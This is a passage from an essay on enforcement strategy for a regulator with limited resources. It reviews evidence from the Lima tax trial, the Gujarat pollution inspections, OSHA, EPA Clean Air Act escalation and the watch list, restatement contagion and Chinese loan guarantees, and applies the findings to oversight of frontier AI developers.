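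The same order would, in theory, solve the laggard problem for the four developers. Suppose again that the fine is 12, full compliance costs 10, D refuses to comply and the regulator can bring one case a year. If D heads the list, it takes up the only case every year and the others are never fined. If the order is A, B, C, D, then A is certain to be fined unless it complies, so it does. B can see that A will comply, which would leave B first in line for the fine, so it complies too. C does the same for the same reason. All three comply fully, and the regulator can still bring its one case against D.

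The regulator would have to be willing to prosecute A for a small lapse while D was doing something much worse. That would be hard to defend in public, and reckless if D's model were about to cause a disaster. If C also turned out to be a laggard, the regulator would prosecute C, leaving D unpunished, though A and B would still comply.

A developer might also try to get a later place on the list by seeming unlikely to reform. Kapon and colleagues faced this problem with taxpayers. Past payments helped predict who would pay, but using them could give people a reason to build a poor payment record. The researchers used past payments to rank about half of the taxpayers and ranked the rest without them.

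### Collecting property tax in Lima

Kapon and colleagues tested the list from April to September 2021 in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima. Their sample was 13,432 taxpayers who had missed the first-quarter deadline and owed more than 100 soles, about $25. The tax office could issue nearly 6,000 legal writs a month but only about 400 garnishment orders, which take money directly from a bank account.

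About half of the taxpayers, chosen at random, went through the usual process. The office notified them all at once, sent writs to most of them and garnished some of them months later, favouring large debts. Nobody learned where they stood in the queue. The researchers ranked the other half every week and divided them into three groups:

- The top 400 people received a letter threatening garnishment, with a deadline about six weeks away on average. This group later grew to 600.
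- The next 400 had 12 weeks, and the letter warned that they could move into the first group at any time.
- Everyone else learned what they owed and that they could move into the second group.

The office garnished 533 people on the priority list and 531 in the usual process. After five months, it had collected 9.2% more from the priority group than from the other group and had sent the priority group about a third as many notices and writs.

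A few large debts can distort a total like this, so Kapon and colleagues also modelled people's weekly decisions to pay and estimated a gain of 7.5%. Their headline figure of roughly 10% comes from the same model, which estimates that the priority list would have raised 10.8% more than the usual process if both halves had received the same number of writs and about the same number of garnishments. The true gain may be larger still, because staff working on the priority list had time to spare and helped with the usual process.

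The office mostly kept its word. Of 805 people in the first group with first-quarter debts, 371 missed their deadline, and the office garnished 353 of them, though 19 days late on average. In the usual process, only 31% of ignored writs led to garnishment. So the office could enforce the priority list even though nearly half of the first group missed the deadline, and the list still raised more money.

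### The middle of the list waited its turn

Taxpayers behaved less strategically than the theory assumes. The model estimates how each letter changed the chance that someone would make a payment in the following week, compared with the ordinary notice:

| Group | What the letter promised | Change in weekly chance of paying |
|---|---|---|
| First | Garnishment after about 6 weeks | +3.6 percentage points |
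| Second | Garnishment after 12 weeks, or sooner if moved up | +0.4 points |
| Third | No date, but possible promotion | −0.7 points |

People in the second group barely reacted, even though they should have seen that their turn was coming. People in the third group paid slightly less than they would have with an ordinary notice, probably because they learned from the letter that they were a low priority. People in the middle of the list therefore responded only when they reached the top.

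Frontier developers might do better, because there are only a few of them and the chain of reasoning is short. But a regulator that announces the order in which it will pursue developers also tells those at the bottom that they have time. They would have a lot of it, because a case against an AI developer could take many months, while the Lima office could reuse its threats every few weeks.

Delay was a problem even in Lima. In theory, people pay as soon as they are threatened, so the smallest batches work best. Kapon and colleagues show why this fails when people take ten days to pay. In their example, a city has 500 debtors and 50 days, and can garnish 20 accounts every ten days. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, it collects from 100. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60% pay, because the threat is less certain, it collects from 150. It can still garnish all 20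 people who refuse in each round.

Deadlines can also be too short, because the office then wastes garnishments on people who were about to pay. In the trial, people had about nine weeks in practice. If the office had strictly enforced the six-week deadline, with smaller batches to keep the number of garnishments about the same, the gain estimated from the model would have been only 1.8%, too small to distinguish from zero.

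Surprisingly, a writ raised the weekly chance of payment by 3.3 points, almost as much as a place in the first group, although the office followed up so few writs. Taxpayers had apparently not learned this, but a company with a legal department probably would.

The threats had some lasting effect. Among people with similarly high scores, being on the priority list cut the next quarter's debt by about 24% of their first-quarter debt. The district later adopted a simpler version, which ranks people by debt alone and threatens two batches of 500. The model predicts that this version raises 11.3% more than the usual process but leads to about 640 garnishments.

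### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The Lima office tried to reach the middle of its list one batch at a time. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in western India, tried the cruder approach of sending inspectors to more factories, chosen at random. The board can close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but it has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require.

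*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial, run with the board, in which half of 960 plants received extra inspections. Each plant in that half was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that supports such trials. This more than doubled the number of inspections. The board could not choose where the extra visits went, and the officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the trial.

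At the end, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Duflo and colleagues (2018), in their *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, report the share of readings below the legal limit and below several multiples of it:

| Readings below | Without extra inspections | Change with extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| The legal limit | 61.4% | +3.7 points |
| Twice the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 points |
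| Five times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 points |
| Ten times the limit | 97.5% | 0.0 points |

Only the change in the top row was statistically significant, and the test was lenient. If the estimates are taken at face value, doubling inspections removed about a tenth of the violations, mostly by moving plants from just above the limit to just below it. The heaviest polluters did not noticeably change.

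Duflo and colleagues think the effect was so weak because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself. Moderate violators had less reason than extreme ones to worry about an inspector, because an extra visit to them was only slightly more likely to lead to further action than a visit to a plant that obeyed the law. At each step in a case, the board left a plant alone about 85% of the time if its last reading was legal, 80% if it was up to twice the limit and 70% if it was more than five times the limit.

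Pursuing a plant takes a lot of work, which may be why the board let so many go. One case in the supplement lasted from September 2008 to June 2009 and took four inspections and two closure orders before the board was satisfied.

### Two readings of the same trial

The Gujarat trial is the closest field test of concentrating inspections on the worst polluters, and one can read it as a defence of the practice. In the researchers' model, half the plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while those the board expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. When the board chooses which plants to inspect, its inspections reduce pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would.

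This is partly because running pollution controls properly cuts a plant's emissions by about half in the supplement's main estimates. A plant at ten times the limit would fall to about five times, which removes far more pollution than bringing a plant from 1.5 times the limit down to 0.7. But only the second plant would then comply with the law. A regulator that wants to cut the most pollution should visit the first plant, while one that wants the most plants to comply should visit the second.

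The other interpretation focuses on plants that were over the limit but not among the worst. About 20% of pollution readings in the comparison group were between the limit and twice the limit, roughly half of all violations. Inspectors seldom visited these plants, and the visits usually didn't disrupt operations. The plants had settled somewhat above the limit, and because the board focused on the dirtiest plants, they had little reason to pollute less.

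We can't tell from the trial whether this attention *caused* them to settle there, since some may have had old equipment. The trial also added inspections without adding penalties for moderate violations, so we can't infer from the small response what these plants would have done if the board had punished them consistently. But the estimated cost to a plant of being pursued rises steeply at the legal limit, which suggests they would have responded to more follow-up.

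Which reading to prefer for AI depends on the kind of harm. If risk comes mostly from one reckless developer, halving that developer's risk may be worth more than bringing three others into compliance. If several developers could each cause a catastrophe through a moderate lapse, the Gujarat approach would leave most of the risk in place.

### What the regulator knows about the middle

The Gujarat board concentrated its visits even though it was bad at telling which plants were dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it could observe less than 2% of the variation in pollution that remained after accounting for a few basic characteristics, such as a plant's region. It still had some ability to pick out heavy polluters. Plants that the researchers measured at more than five times the limit received about 0.7 more visits over the next year than compliant plants, against an average of 1.4,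 though the board never saw those measurements.

Duflo and colleagues simulated 900 plants and found that a regulator with better information should focus less tightly on the worst ones. When the regulator could observe only 15% of the unexplained variation in pollution, the best policy was to concentrate inspections on the few plants that looked dirtiest. When it could observe 60%, it did better to spread inspections more widely. A well-informed regulator can be confident that a moderately dirty plant really is dirty, and some of those plants can clean up cheaply.

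This is a good argument for funding tests of AI models before funding prosecutions. With poor tests, an AI regulator may be right to start with whichever developer looks most alarming, but the others will learn that they only need to look slightly less alarming than that one. Better tests would make it worthwhile to pursue the others too.

Cheap reminders are no substitute for enforcement. Shortly before the final measurements, the Gujarat board sent some plants a letter restating their legal duties, but it had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. Ordinary notices also had almost no effect in Lima, and the letters that did work gave a date and a consequence.

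### The worst workplace or the most useful visit

A regulator could also ignore rank and inspect wherever a visit would do the most good. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme that targeted dangerous workplaces but allocated some inspections at random. Using those random inspections, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection led, on average, to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

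Inspecting the most dangerous workplace may prevent fewer injuries than inspecting a safer one. Suppose a foundry is expected to have 40 serious injuries, of which an inspection would prevent one, and a warehouse is expected to have 20, of which an inspection would prevent four. A rule that ranks workplaces by expected injuries would send the inspector to the foundry.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict both quantities. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. It could have prevented nearly as many by inspecting those with the highest *expected* number of injuries. Cases like the foundry must therefore be fairly unusual, and a regulator loses little by targeting the worst workplaces if it can predict which they will be.

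Past injury records are a poorer guide to which firms to inspect. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* notes that targeting by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many firms that were obeying the rules and missed others that under-reported their injuries. A high injury rate in one year can also be due to chance, as can an AI developer's poor ranking by accidents. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel urge OSHA to use predictions to choose its inspections.

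Choosing the most useful visits protects middling firms from inspection less than a rank rule does. The warehouse in the example has half as many injuries as the foundry and still gets the inspector. A complicated prediction also makes it hard for a firm to work out how to be just safe enough to avoid a visit. But the firm may not see how becoming safer would lower its chance of a visit.

The estimates compare workplaces that inspectors visited with similar ones that they did not, so they don't capture how employers would behave if they knew the rule. A visit would change little at a workplace whose employer ignores inspectors, so the rule would send fewer inspectors there. As with the scores in Lima, a firm that knew this could avoid some visits by refusing to change.

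## Environmental enforcement records

Field trials mostly show how people respond soon after a rule changes. Regulators' ordinary records cover many more firms and years, long enough for firms to learn how the regulator chooses its cases. The drawback is that these firms were not randomly assigned to rules.

Some of the best records come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces air and water pollution laws together with the states. They contain little evidence that cleaner plants began to pollute more like the worst ones, and some evidence of the opposite. But the enforcement rules were not based on how plants ranked against each other, so the records are better evidence about alternative rules than about penalising only the worst firm.

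### How a plant becomes a high-priority violator

Under the Clean Air Act, regulators sort plants into three groups. Most are in compliance. A plant becomes an ordinary violator when an inspector finds a violation or the plant reports one itself. If the violation is especially serious or one of a series, regulators can classify the plant as a *high-priority violator*. It then faces more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for fixing the problem.

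Until 2014, EPA had ten general categories of high-priority violation, plus a table of thresholds for breaches of emission limits. *EPA's Clean Air Act Watch List* (2011), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists the ten categories. They included building a plant without the required permit, breaking a standard for toxic emissions, and monitoring so poorly that regulators couldn't tell whether the plant complied. Another covered "chronic or recalcitrant violators" whose offences would not have qualified individually.

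Brooks, the director of EPA's air enforcement division, cut the ten categories to six in *Revision of U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Enforcement Response Policy* (2014). A breach of an emission limit now usually has to last or recur for at least seven days to qualify, and chronic violators no longer have their own category.

None of these categories depends on how a plant compares with others. A refinery built without a permit qualifies even if every other refinery in the state is dirtier, and any number of plants can qualify at once. EPA therefore uses a fixed-standard rule to decide which plants enter the strict group and a record rule to decide how to treat them after that.

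*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how this worked at a Texas oil refinery. The refinery had a history of minor violations when, in 2011, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up, a pipeline leaked benzene, and the refinery became a high-priority violator. The next year it had another minor release, much like the earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. The extra scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it left the strict group in 2013. A plant can leave only after it has fixed every outstanding violation, including minor ones that would not have put it in the group.

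Brooks's policy gives regulators 45 days to notify the plant and 180 days to take formal action. If they miss the second deadline, they should normally have a timetable for the case within another 45 days. The penalty should take back whatever the plant gained by breaking the law and add an amount based on how serious the violation was. This penalty resembles the most successful ones in Liu and colleagues' laboratory experiments, which removed the lowest contributor's advantage and then charged a little more.

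Enforcement cases often ran late. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Oversight and Policy for High Priority Violations of Clean Air Act* (2009) warned that the delays could undermine deterrence and give violators an unfair economic advantage.

### What the escalation achieves

Blundell and colleagues followed 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. The difference in treatment between the groups was large:

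| In an average quarter | In compliance | Ordinary violator | High-priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

About 88% of the plants never left compliance, and only 4% ever became high-priority violators. Compliance looks much higher than in Harrington's model, where firms in the light group violate all the time. But inspectors visited a compliant plant only about once every three years, so some plants recorded as compliant were probably breaking rules without being caught.

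The averages can't show whether escalating fines reduce pollution, because high-priority violators might pay more for committing worse violations. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which a plant that is out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment. They estimated how large a burden investment, fines and high-priority status must be to explain the choices plants made. Then they changed the fines in the model and calculated how the plants would respond.

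| | Actual policy, as modelled | Equal fines for all violators | Double fines for high-priority violators | Fines equal to the extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violators | 3.4% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| High-priority violators | 1.3% | 30.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Chance of inspection per quarter | 9.3% | 20.2% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Average fine per plant per quarter | $300 | $300 | $350 | $54,760 |
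| Pollution damage per plant per quarter | $1.51 million | $3.97 million | $1.47 million | $1.31 million |

The second column shows a scenario with the same total fines but without the escalation or the other burdens of high-priority status. Pollution damage rises by 164% in the published version of the paper, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020). Without escalation, fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage at its actual level.

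Nearly all of this benefit comes from differences between plants. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that every plant had the same costs, removing escalation raised damage by only about 21%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Some plants for which cleanup is expensive ignore an ordinary fine but respond to the much larger fines and closer scrutiny that follow. Without escalation, these plants would become laggards. They would also take up inspectors' time, which is why the inspection rate more than doubles in the second column.

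A record rule can therefore reduce the number of laggards, which a flat fine on the worst firm can't do if that firm would rather pay than improve. This is the best evidence in EPA's records for using a record rule.

The rule has much less effect on ordinary violators. Doubling the fines for high-priority violators leaves the share of ordinary violators at 3.4%, much as Friesen's theory predicts, since harsher penalties in the strict group should have little effect on firms outside it. The last column shows how lenient the actual policy is towards ordinary violators. High-priority violators pay about 13 times as much but do only about twice as much damage. If each violator paid for the extra damage it caused, the share of ordinary violators would fall by more than half.

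Economists explain EPA's leniency toward smaller violations by pointing out that if a small violation already brings a severe fine, a plant has less to lose by committing a larger one. Severe fines are also hard to impose, and charging for the full damage would make the average fine 182 times as large. Still, about one plant in thirty is an ordinary violator at any time, partly because EPA saves its largest penalties for worse cases.

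These results come from simulations that assume plants know how the regulator will treat them. Blundell and colleagues also had emissions data for only two of the seven years, 2008 and 2011. I trust the direction of the results more than the exact percentages.

### When Florida got tougher on the worst violators

A policy change in Florida gives more direct evidence about the plants in the middle. In June 2012, EPA reviewed the state's environmental regulator and found its penalties for high-priority violations inadequate. Florida then raised those penalties but, as *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) shows, did not noticeably change its treatment of ordinary violators.

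If the worry about targeting were right, ordinary violators should have carried on as before, since the tougher penalties fell on somebody else. Blundell compared manufacturing plants in Florida with similar plants in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina, before and after the review. Compliance rose in Florida relative to the other states in all three groups:

- plants with a clean record before the review, which improved least;
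- plants that had been ordinary violators;
- plants that had been high-priority violators.

Emissions of harmful pollutants fell by about 31%. The plants that Blundell expected to have the highest compliance costs improved the most, although they should have responded least to a simple fine. This is consistent with a rule that bases enforcement on a plant's record, because these plants are the most likely to enter the strict group and stay there.

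Ordinary violators had good reason to take notice, because any of them could become a high-priority violator with its next violation, whatever other plants did.

The rise in Florida's penalties relative to other states was not statistically significant, and most of it came after 2013, when plants had already begun to improve. Inspections of high-priority violators did rise significantly compared with the rest of the country. Plants may also have heard about the federal review and expected the state to get tougher on everyone. This could explain why ordinary violators improved in Florida but not in the simulation with doubled fines. It would also mean we can't credit the whole improvement to penalties on the worst plants.

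### Putting unfinished cases on a list

EPA also kept a watch list of high-priority violators, which it created in 2004 and updated every month. A plant went on the list if regulators suspected a high-priority violation and neither EPA nor the state had taken enforcement action within nine months of discovering it. The version that became public in November 2011 named 464 facilities, about 380 of them industrial, according to Arnold & Porter.

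EPA's *May 2013 CAA Watch List* (2013) was a list of unfinished cases rather than of the worst polluters. It carries a notice that it does not identify which alleged violations pose the greatest risk. A plant with a severe leak would stay off the list if the state sued it promptly, while a plant with a less serious violation could go on it if the state did nothing.

The EPA meant its Clean Air Act watch list for its own staff, but journalists obtained it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Poisoned Places* described the listed plants as ones that appeared to have escaped regulators' scrutiny. In *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, Evans (2016) found that a plant's chance of being in violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after it first went on the list. The list's publication cut that chance by 15 to 23 points.

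Some listed plants would have fixed their problems anyway, because plants tend to be added to such a list when their problems are at their worst. This explanation is less convincing for the effect of publication, because journalists determined the timing.

Publicity had no significant effect on the students in Cason and colleagues' experiment, but factory owners have more to fear from it. Arnold & Porter warned companies that environmental groups might use the list to choose whom to sue, and that it could help lawyers bring claims for people harmed by pollution.

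The list also affected plants that were close to appearing on it. States do most of the enforcement under the Clean Air Act, and a long list of neglected cases made a state look bad. *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement* (Evans and Stafford, 2019) found that as cases came close to meeting the criteria, the average state regulator acted to reduce the chance of its plants being listed, with a larger change in Texas than in California. A high-priority violator in its eighth month without enforcement therefore had more reason to expect it.

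This effect came from a fixed deadline. If EPA had instead listed the ten most neglected cases in the country, a state could have stayed off the list as long as other states had worse cases. A similar deadline could require AI regulators to publish any serious case they had left unresolved for nine months, whichever company it involved. EPA dropped the watch list in 2014, and utilities whose plants had been on it approved, according to Utility Dive.

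### One mill's fine and its neighbours

The strongest evidence against the worry about targeting comes from American pulp and paper mills, which discharge wastewater into rivers under Clean Water Act limits. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills in the state was almost as strong as on the fined mill.

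In an average month, about 98% of mills were within their limits for the main pollutants. In a state with 50 mills, that means roughly one violation a month. After a fine, the rate would fall to about one every three months.

The effect of fines on pollution is hard to measure. Regulators impose fines where there are violations, so a simple comparison would show more violations in places with more fines. Shimshack and Ward instead look at what happens after a fine, and separate the fined mill from others under the same regulator. The other mills have lost no money and have no new order to obey, so if they pollute less, the most likely reason is that they now think the regulator is more willing to punish them. Shimshack and Ward call this perceived willingness the regulator's reputation.

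A state might become stricter in several ways at once, and the estimated effect of a fine would then include the effects of the other changes. Shimshack and Ward estimated the effect of inspections separately, which rules out inspections as the explanation. An earlier version of their paper (Shimshack and Ward 2002) found that inspections increased compliance only slightly and that milder enforcement actions had much less effect than fines. A general change in a regulator's attitude would be harder to rule out.

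In *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward found that many mills whose discharges were usually below the legal limit cut them further when regulators fined another mill. Mills that had been in violation often went well below the limit too. In the four-developer example, this would be like A rising above 80 after a fine on D, rather than falling as feared.

This behaviour makes sense because a mill can't control its discharges exactly. Suppose the limit is 100, and a mill's monthly discharge is equally likely to fall anywhere within 50 of the level it aims for. A mill that aims for 60 will exceed the limit one month in ten. A manager who sees a neighbour fined and concludes that a violation will be costly can halve the risk by aiming for 55. Equipment that a mill installs to meet a strict limit on one pollutant may also remove others.

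An AI developer is in a similar position if its models' results vary from one safety test to the next. It would have reason to aim well above a required score if it expected the regulator to act on a failure.

### Did the fines go to the worst mills?

Whom regulators fined matters a great deal for the question of targeting, but Shimshack and Ward's result is an average over fines, so it doesn't separate fines on notorious polluters from fines on ordinary violators. The distinction may not have mattered much, because only about 2% of mills were in violation in a given month, so in many states any mill over its limit would have been among the worst.

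A mill's manager could conclude from a neighbour's fine either that the regulator fines mills that exceed their limits or that it fines whichever mill is dirtiest. Only the first conclusion gives a mill in the middle a reason to change, and the size of the response suggests that most managers drew it. The limits applied to each mill separately, so a mill that exceeded its limit was legally liable even if another mill was dirtier.

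The evidence from the mills shows that a regulator can influence a whole industry by penalising one firm, which is encouraging for an understaffed AI regulator. We can't tell from it whether the effect would hold if the regulator announced, or everyone could see, that it would only ever penalise the worst firms.

The response also depends on whether enforcement is strong enough to take seriously. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied 508 large chemical plants from 1995 to 2001, including how they responded to federal penalties on other plants. Making penalties more likely or larger reduced pollution where enforcement was already strong, and raising the likelihood worked better. Where enforcement was weak, a small increase in either was associated with more pollution.

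Earnhart and Friesen suggest that some managers comply because they think it is right, and that a small threat makes them weigh the costs instead. California's $1 million maximum penalty could have this effect on a developer with billions in revenue, though this is speculative. The finding that a penalty's likelihood matters more than its size is useful for any regulator choosing between one enormous case and several moderate ones.

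The same study measured each plant's discharge as a percentage of its permitted amount, so it can be used to check for bunching. If plants were aiming just to pass, the typical plant would discharge close to 100% of its permitted amount. The average was 32%, although the highest reading was about nine times the permitted amount. Paper mills discharged about half of what they were allowed of one major pollutant.

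Most plants did not discharge right up to the legal limit, though an average can hide a cluster of plants just inside it, and some permits may have set loose limits. Plants also report their own discharges, although lying about them is a crime. The moderate violators in Gujarat are a better example of firms in the middle that a regulator mostly left alone.

### Setting the standard by the best plants

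A fixed-standard rule works poorly if the standard is badly set, and legislators may not know how much an industry can achieve. The Clean Air Act's section on toxic air pollutants solves this by basing limits on the cleanest plants. For each type of plant, EPA must set a limit at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of existing plants for which it has data, or by the best five if there are fewer than 30 plants of that type.

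Suppose an industry has 100 plants. The cleanest 12 emit 10 units each on average, a typical plant emits 40, and the dirtiest emits 100. The limit is then 10 or lower. If the dirtiest plant doubles its emissions, the limit doesn't change. A typical plant that lets its emissions rise to 99 is still cleaner than the dirtiest, but it doesn't benefit from this because it has to meet the same limit either way.

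This method differs from a rank rule because it compares plants with the best ones, and EPA makes the comparison before enforcement starts. Once the limit exists, whether a plant complies doesn't depend on how other plants perform. Selective enforcement could still undo this. If EPA had staff for only one case a year and always chose the dirtiest plant, the typical plant would again need only 99.

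The evidence on results is mixed. Fraas and Egorenkov (2017), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, examined five of the most expensive early rules for toxic emissions, which EPA issued between 1995 and 2000. Printing plants and paper mills made important reductions between the final rule's publication and the compliance deadline, but the paper mills' reductions were smaller than EPA had projected.

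This method needs enough firms, which is a problem in applying it to AI. With four developers at 80, 60, 55 and 30, the "best five" are all of them, and the average is about 56, well below the 70 in the example's law. D, the developer at 30, now affects the standard too. If D falls to 10, the standard drops to about 51. A regulator of frontier AI would have to use a smaller group, such as the best two, whose average here is 70.

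A small group creates a different problem because each leader can see its own effect on the standard. If the regulator averages the best two, every 10 points that A gains raise the standard by 5. A might hold back to avoid a stricter rule later, especially if the regulator recalculates the standard every year. But A may instead welcome the increase, since it will already meet the new standard while its rivals have to spend money to catch up. A's choice depends largely on whether it is comfortably ahead and expects to stay there.

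The "industry-consensus best practices" in California's SB 53 can fall well below what the best developer does, because a consensus is whatever most developers agree on, and weaker developers help shape it.

### England's water companies

Nine large regional companies treat England's sewage, about as few firms as develop frontier AI. The Environment Agency rates each company every year from one to four stars, using measures such as pollution incidents and compliance with permits. Ofwat, which regulates their prices, has set some targets at the level reached by the best quarter of companies, and companies that miss their targets must return money to customers through lower bills.

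In principle, this combines public comparison with standards taken from better-performing peers. Yet serious pollution incidents rose sharply in 2024, and the Environment Agency's ratings for that year were worse overall than for 2023.

One reason may be that a poor rating hurts a water company less than it would hurt most businesses. Households can't switch to another supplier, so a one-star company keeps its customers. AI developers can lose customers more easily, because a business that distrusts one model can often move to another.

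Lack of money is probably another reason. Sewers and treatment works are expensive and take years to replace, and some companies, most famously Thames Water, have large debts. Like the developer with only 4 in the bank, such a company may be unable to pay for the work even if it knows what it should do and how far behind it is. Fining it can make this worse, so a regulator may need to force a change of owner or management instead.

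Comparison also works poorly when every company gets worse, because a target based on what the best quarter currently achieve becomes easier to meet. Ofwat can avoid this by fixing the target in advance. The Environment Agency's star ratings are similarly protected because they depend on thresholds rather than rank, so nearly the whole industry can receive a low rating in the same year.

Heavy rain and old sewers can make several companies pollute more at once, and better monitoring can uncover incidents that would previously have gone unnoticed, so the decline does not prove a race to the middle. Blaming targeting would require evidence that the better companies reduced their efforts because regulators were busy with the worst, and rising incident counts alone can't establish that.

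## Records from securities, banking, student loans and hospitals

A company caught misstating its profits has to correct its accounts, and the correction usually shows when the misstatement began. Researchers can therefore see whether other companies started to cheat after a rival was exposed, and whether the regulator's punishment of the rival made a difference. There is seldom such a clear record of when a water company or factory began breaking the rules.

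Regulators in four other American fields choose their targets in different ways. Bank supervisors pay most attention to the largest banks, the brokers' regulator looks for outliers, and colleges lose federal aid if their student loan default rate exceeds a fixed limit. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, uses something close to a pure rank rule by penalising the worst quarter of hospitals.

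### Do firms copy a rival that gets caught?

*Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management* (Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) studied 2,376 American companies that corrected their accounts between 1997 and 2008 after overstating their profits or booking them too early. On average, the misstatements began 2.6 years before the companies announced the corrections.

Other companies learn from an announcement how the trick worked and what happened to a company that used it. If the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company reporting, takes no action, a rival may conclude that cheating carries little penalty and try it too.

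For each company, Kedia and colleagues calculated the share of companies in its industry, and the share in its metropolitan area, that had announced a correction in the past year. They then checked whether the company went on to begin misstating its own profits. Pressure on an industry might lead many companies to cheat at once without copying each other, so the researchers separately counted rivals that had already begun misstating profits but had not yet admitted it.

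About 2.4% of companies began misstating their profits in an average year. In 1997–1999, a company was about 15% more likely to begin if its industry had many recent announcements than if it had few, which would raise the average rate from 2.4% to just under 2.8%. The increase was 11% in 2000–2002. It faded in 2003–2005, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had tightened the rules on company accounts, then reappeared within industries in 2006–2008. Kedia and colleagues suspect that the law's deterrent effect had worn off.

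Companies seemed to learn specific methods. After a rival corrected its revenue figures, others in the industry were more likely to start misstating revenue. They also followed large companies more than small ones.

Kedia and colleagues found that companies copied mild misstatements but not the most severe quarter of them, which is the most relevant result for targeting. They compare this to drivers who speed because others do, but who would not commit murder because others do. If that is right, a regulator that pursues only the worst offenders leaves alone the violations that other firms copy. Firms would then drift towards moderate violations by imitation, even if none of them was deliberately trying to stay just ahead of the worst.

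### Did punishment stop the copying?

Kedia and colleagues conclude that companies did not copy a rival that the SEC had punished, but the numbers are less clear. In this table, a higher estimate means more copying within the industry, and the p-value is the chance of a result at least that far from zero if there were no copying.

| Period | After corrections with SEC action | After corrections without SEC action |
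|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | 29.5 (p = 0.33) | 12.7 (p = 0.01) |
| 2000–2002 | 4.3 (p = 0.20) | 5.4 (p < 0.01) |
| 2003–2005 | 7.8 (p = 0.25) | 1.9 (p = 0.40) |
| 2006–2008 | 7.8 (p = 0.18) | 2.4 (p = 0.08) |

Only the right-hand column contains estimates that chance would rarely produce, but the left-hand estimates are larger in three of the four periods. The left-hand estimates are imprecise because the SEC acted against only 291 of the 2,376 companies. They are compatible with punishment stopping all copying or making no difference. The result for severe misstatements has the same weakness, since these were also a minority of cases and their estimates vary widely between periods.

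The data also cover only companies that eventually got caught. A company that copied its rival and got away with it would look honest.

Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins (2026) cast doubt on whether the copying happened. In *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?*, they reproduced the original results but found that those results depended on how the original researchers had measured key variables. After reducing measurement error, they found that the other companies had been manipulating their accounts at the same time as the exposed company, and became *less* aggressive after its announcement. The decline was clearest among companies whose accounting had been most aggressive.

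The later study deserves more weight because it reproduced the earlier result and then identified what that result depended on. It suggests that exposing one company restrains others, a form of spillover deterrence. It does not settle how much deterrence a penalty adds beyond exposure, which a regulator who can bring only one case would most like to know.

### Whose punishment a firm takes seriously

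Evidence from China helps explain which firms respond when a regulator punishes one of them. Listed Chinese companies often guarantee bank loans to private businesses connected to their controlling shareholders. If the private business defaults, the listed company pays, so its small shareholders lose money on a loan that benefited someone else. Regulators began punishing fraudulent guarantees in the 2000s.

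*Punish One, Teach A Hundred* (D'Acunto, Weber and Xie, 2022) studies the first time regulators punished a state-owned company in each prefecture, a unit of local government. Other state-owned companies in the same prefecture then cut their loan guarantees by 2.4 percentage points of total assets, or 24 million yuan for a company with assets of 1 billion yuan. They cut lawful guarantees as well as fraudulent ones.

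Local companies that were not state-owned barely reacted, and neither did state-owned companies elsewhere. The regulator and the media had publicized the punishment, so all of these companies could learn the same facts. D'Acunto and colleagues argue that managers respond more when the punished company resembles their own. They found a similar pattern when they compared companies by industry instead of location.

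The reaction was similar whether local politicians visited companies often or rarely. This is some evidence against the explanation that local officials told state-owned companies to cut their guarantees, though officials can apply pressure without a visit.

Managers' own interests also affected the reaction. Chief executives within two years of compulsory retirement reacted less than younger ones, whose careers had more to lose. Recently appointed chief executives reacted more, probably because they could blame the existing guarantees on their predecessors. The reaction was also larger when the punished company's share price had fallen further.

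This is a problem for a regulator that always picks the most extreme case. If D in the four-developer example is notorious, B and C can tell themselves that a respectable company wouldn't be punished that way. Fining a more ordinary violator might lead them to change more, even if the violation was less serious. The Chinese study does not test this directly, because it doesn't compare punishing the worst companies with punishing typical ones.

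It also suggests that other companies will learn little from a penalty too small for investors to notice. California's maximum fine could easily be that small.

### Watching the largest banks

A regulator can rank firms by size rather than conduct. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides the country into 12 districts, whose boundaries date from its founding law of 1913. Each district's Reserve Bank supervises the banking companies based there and gives the largest the most attention.

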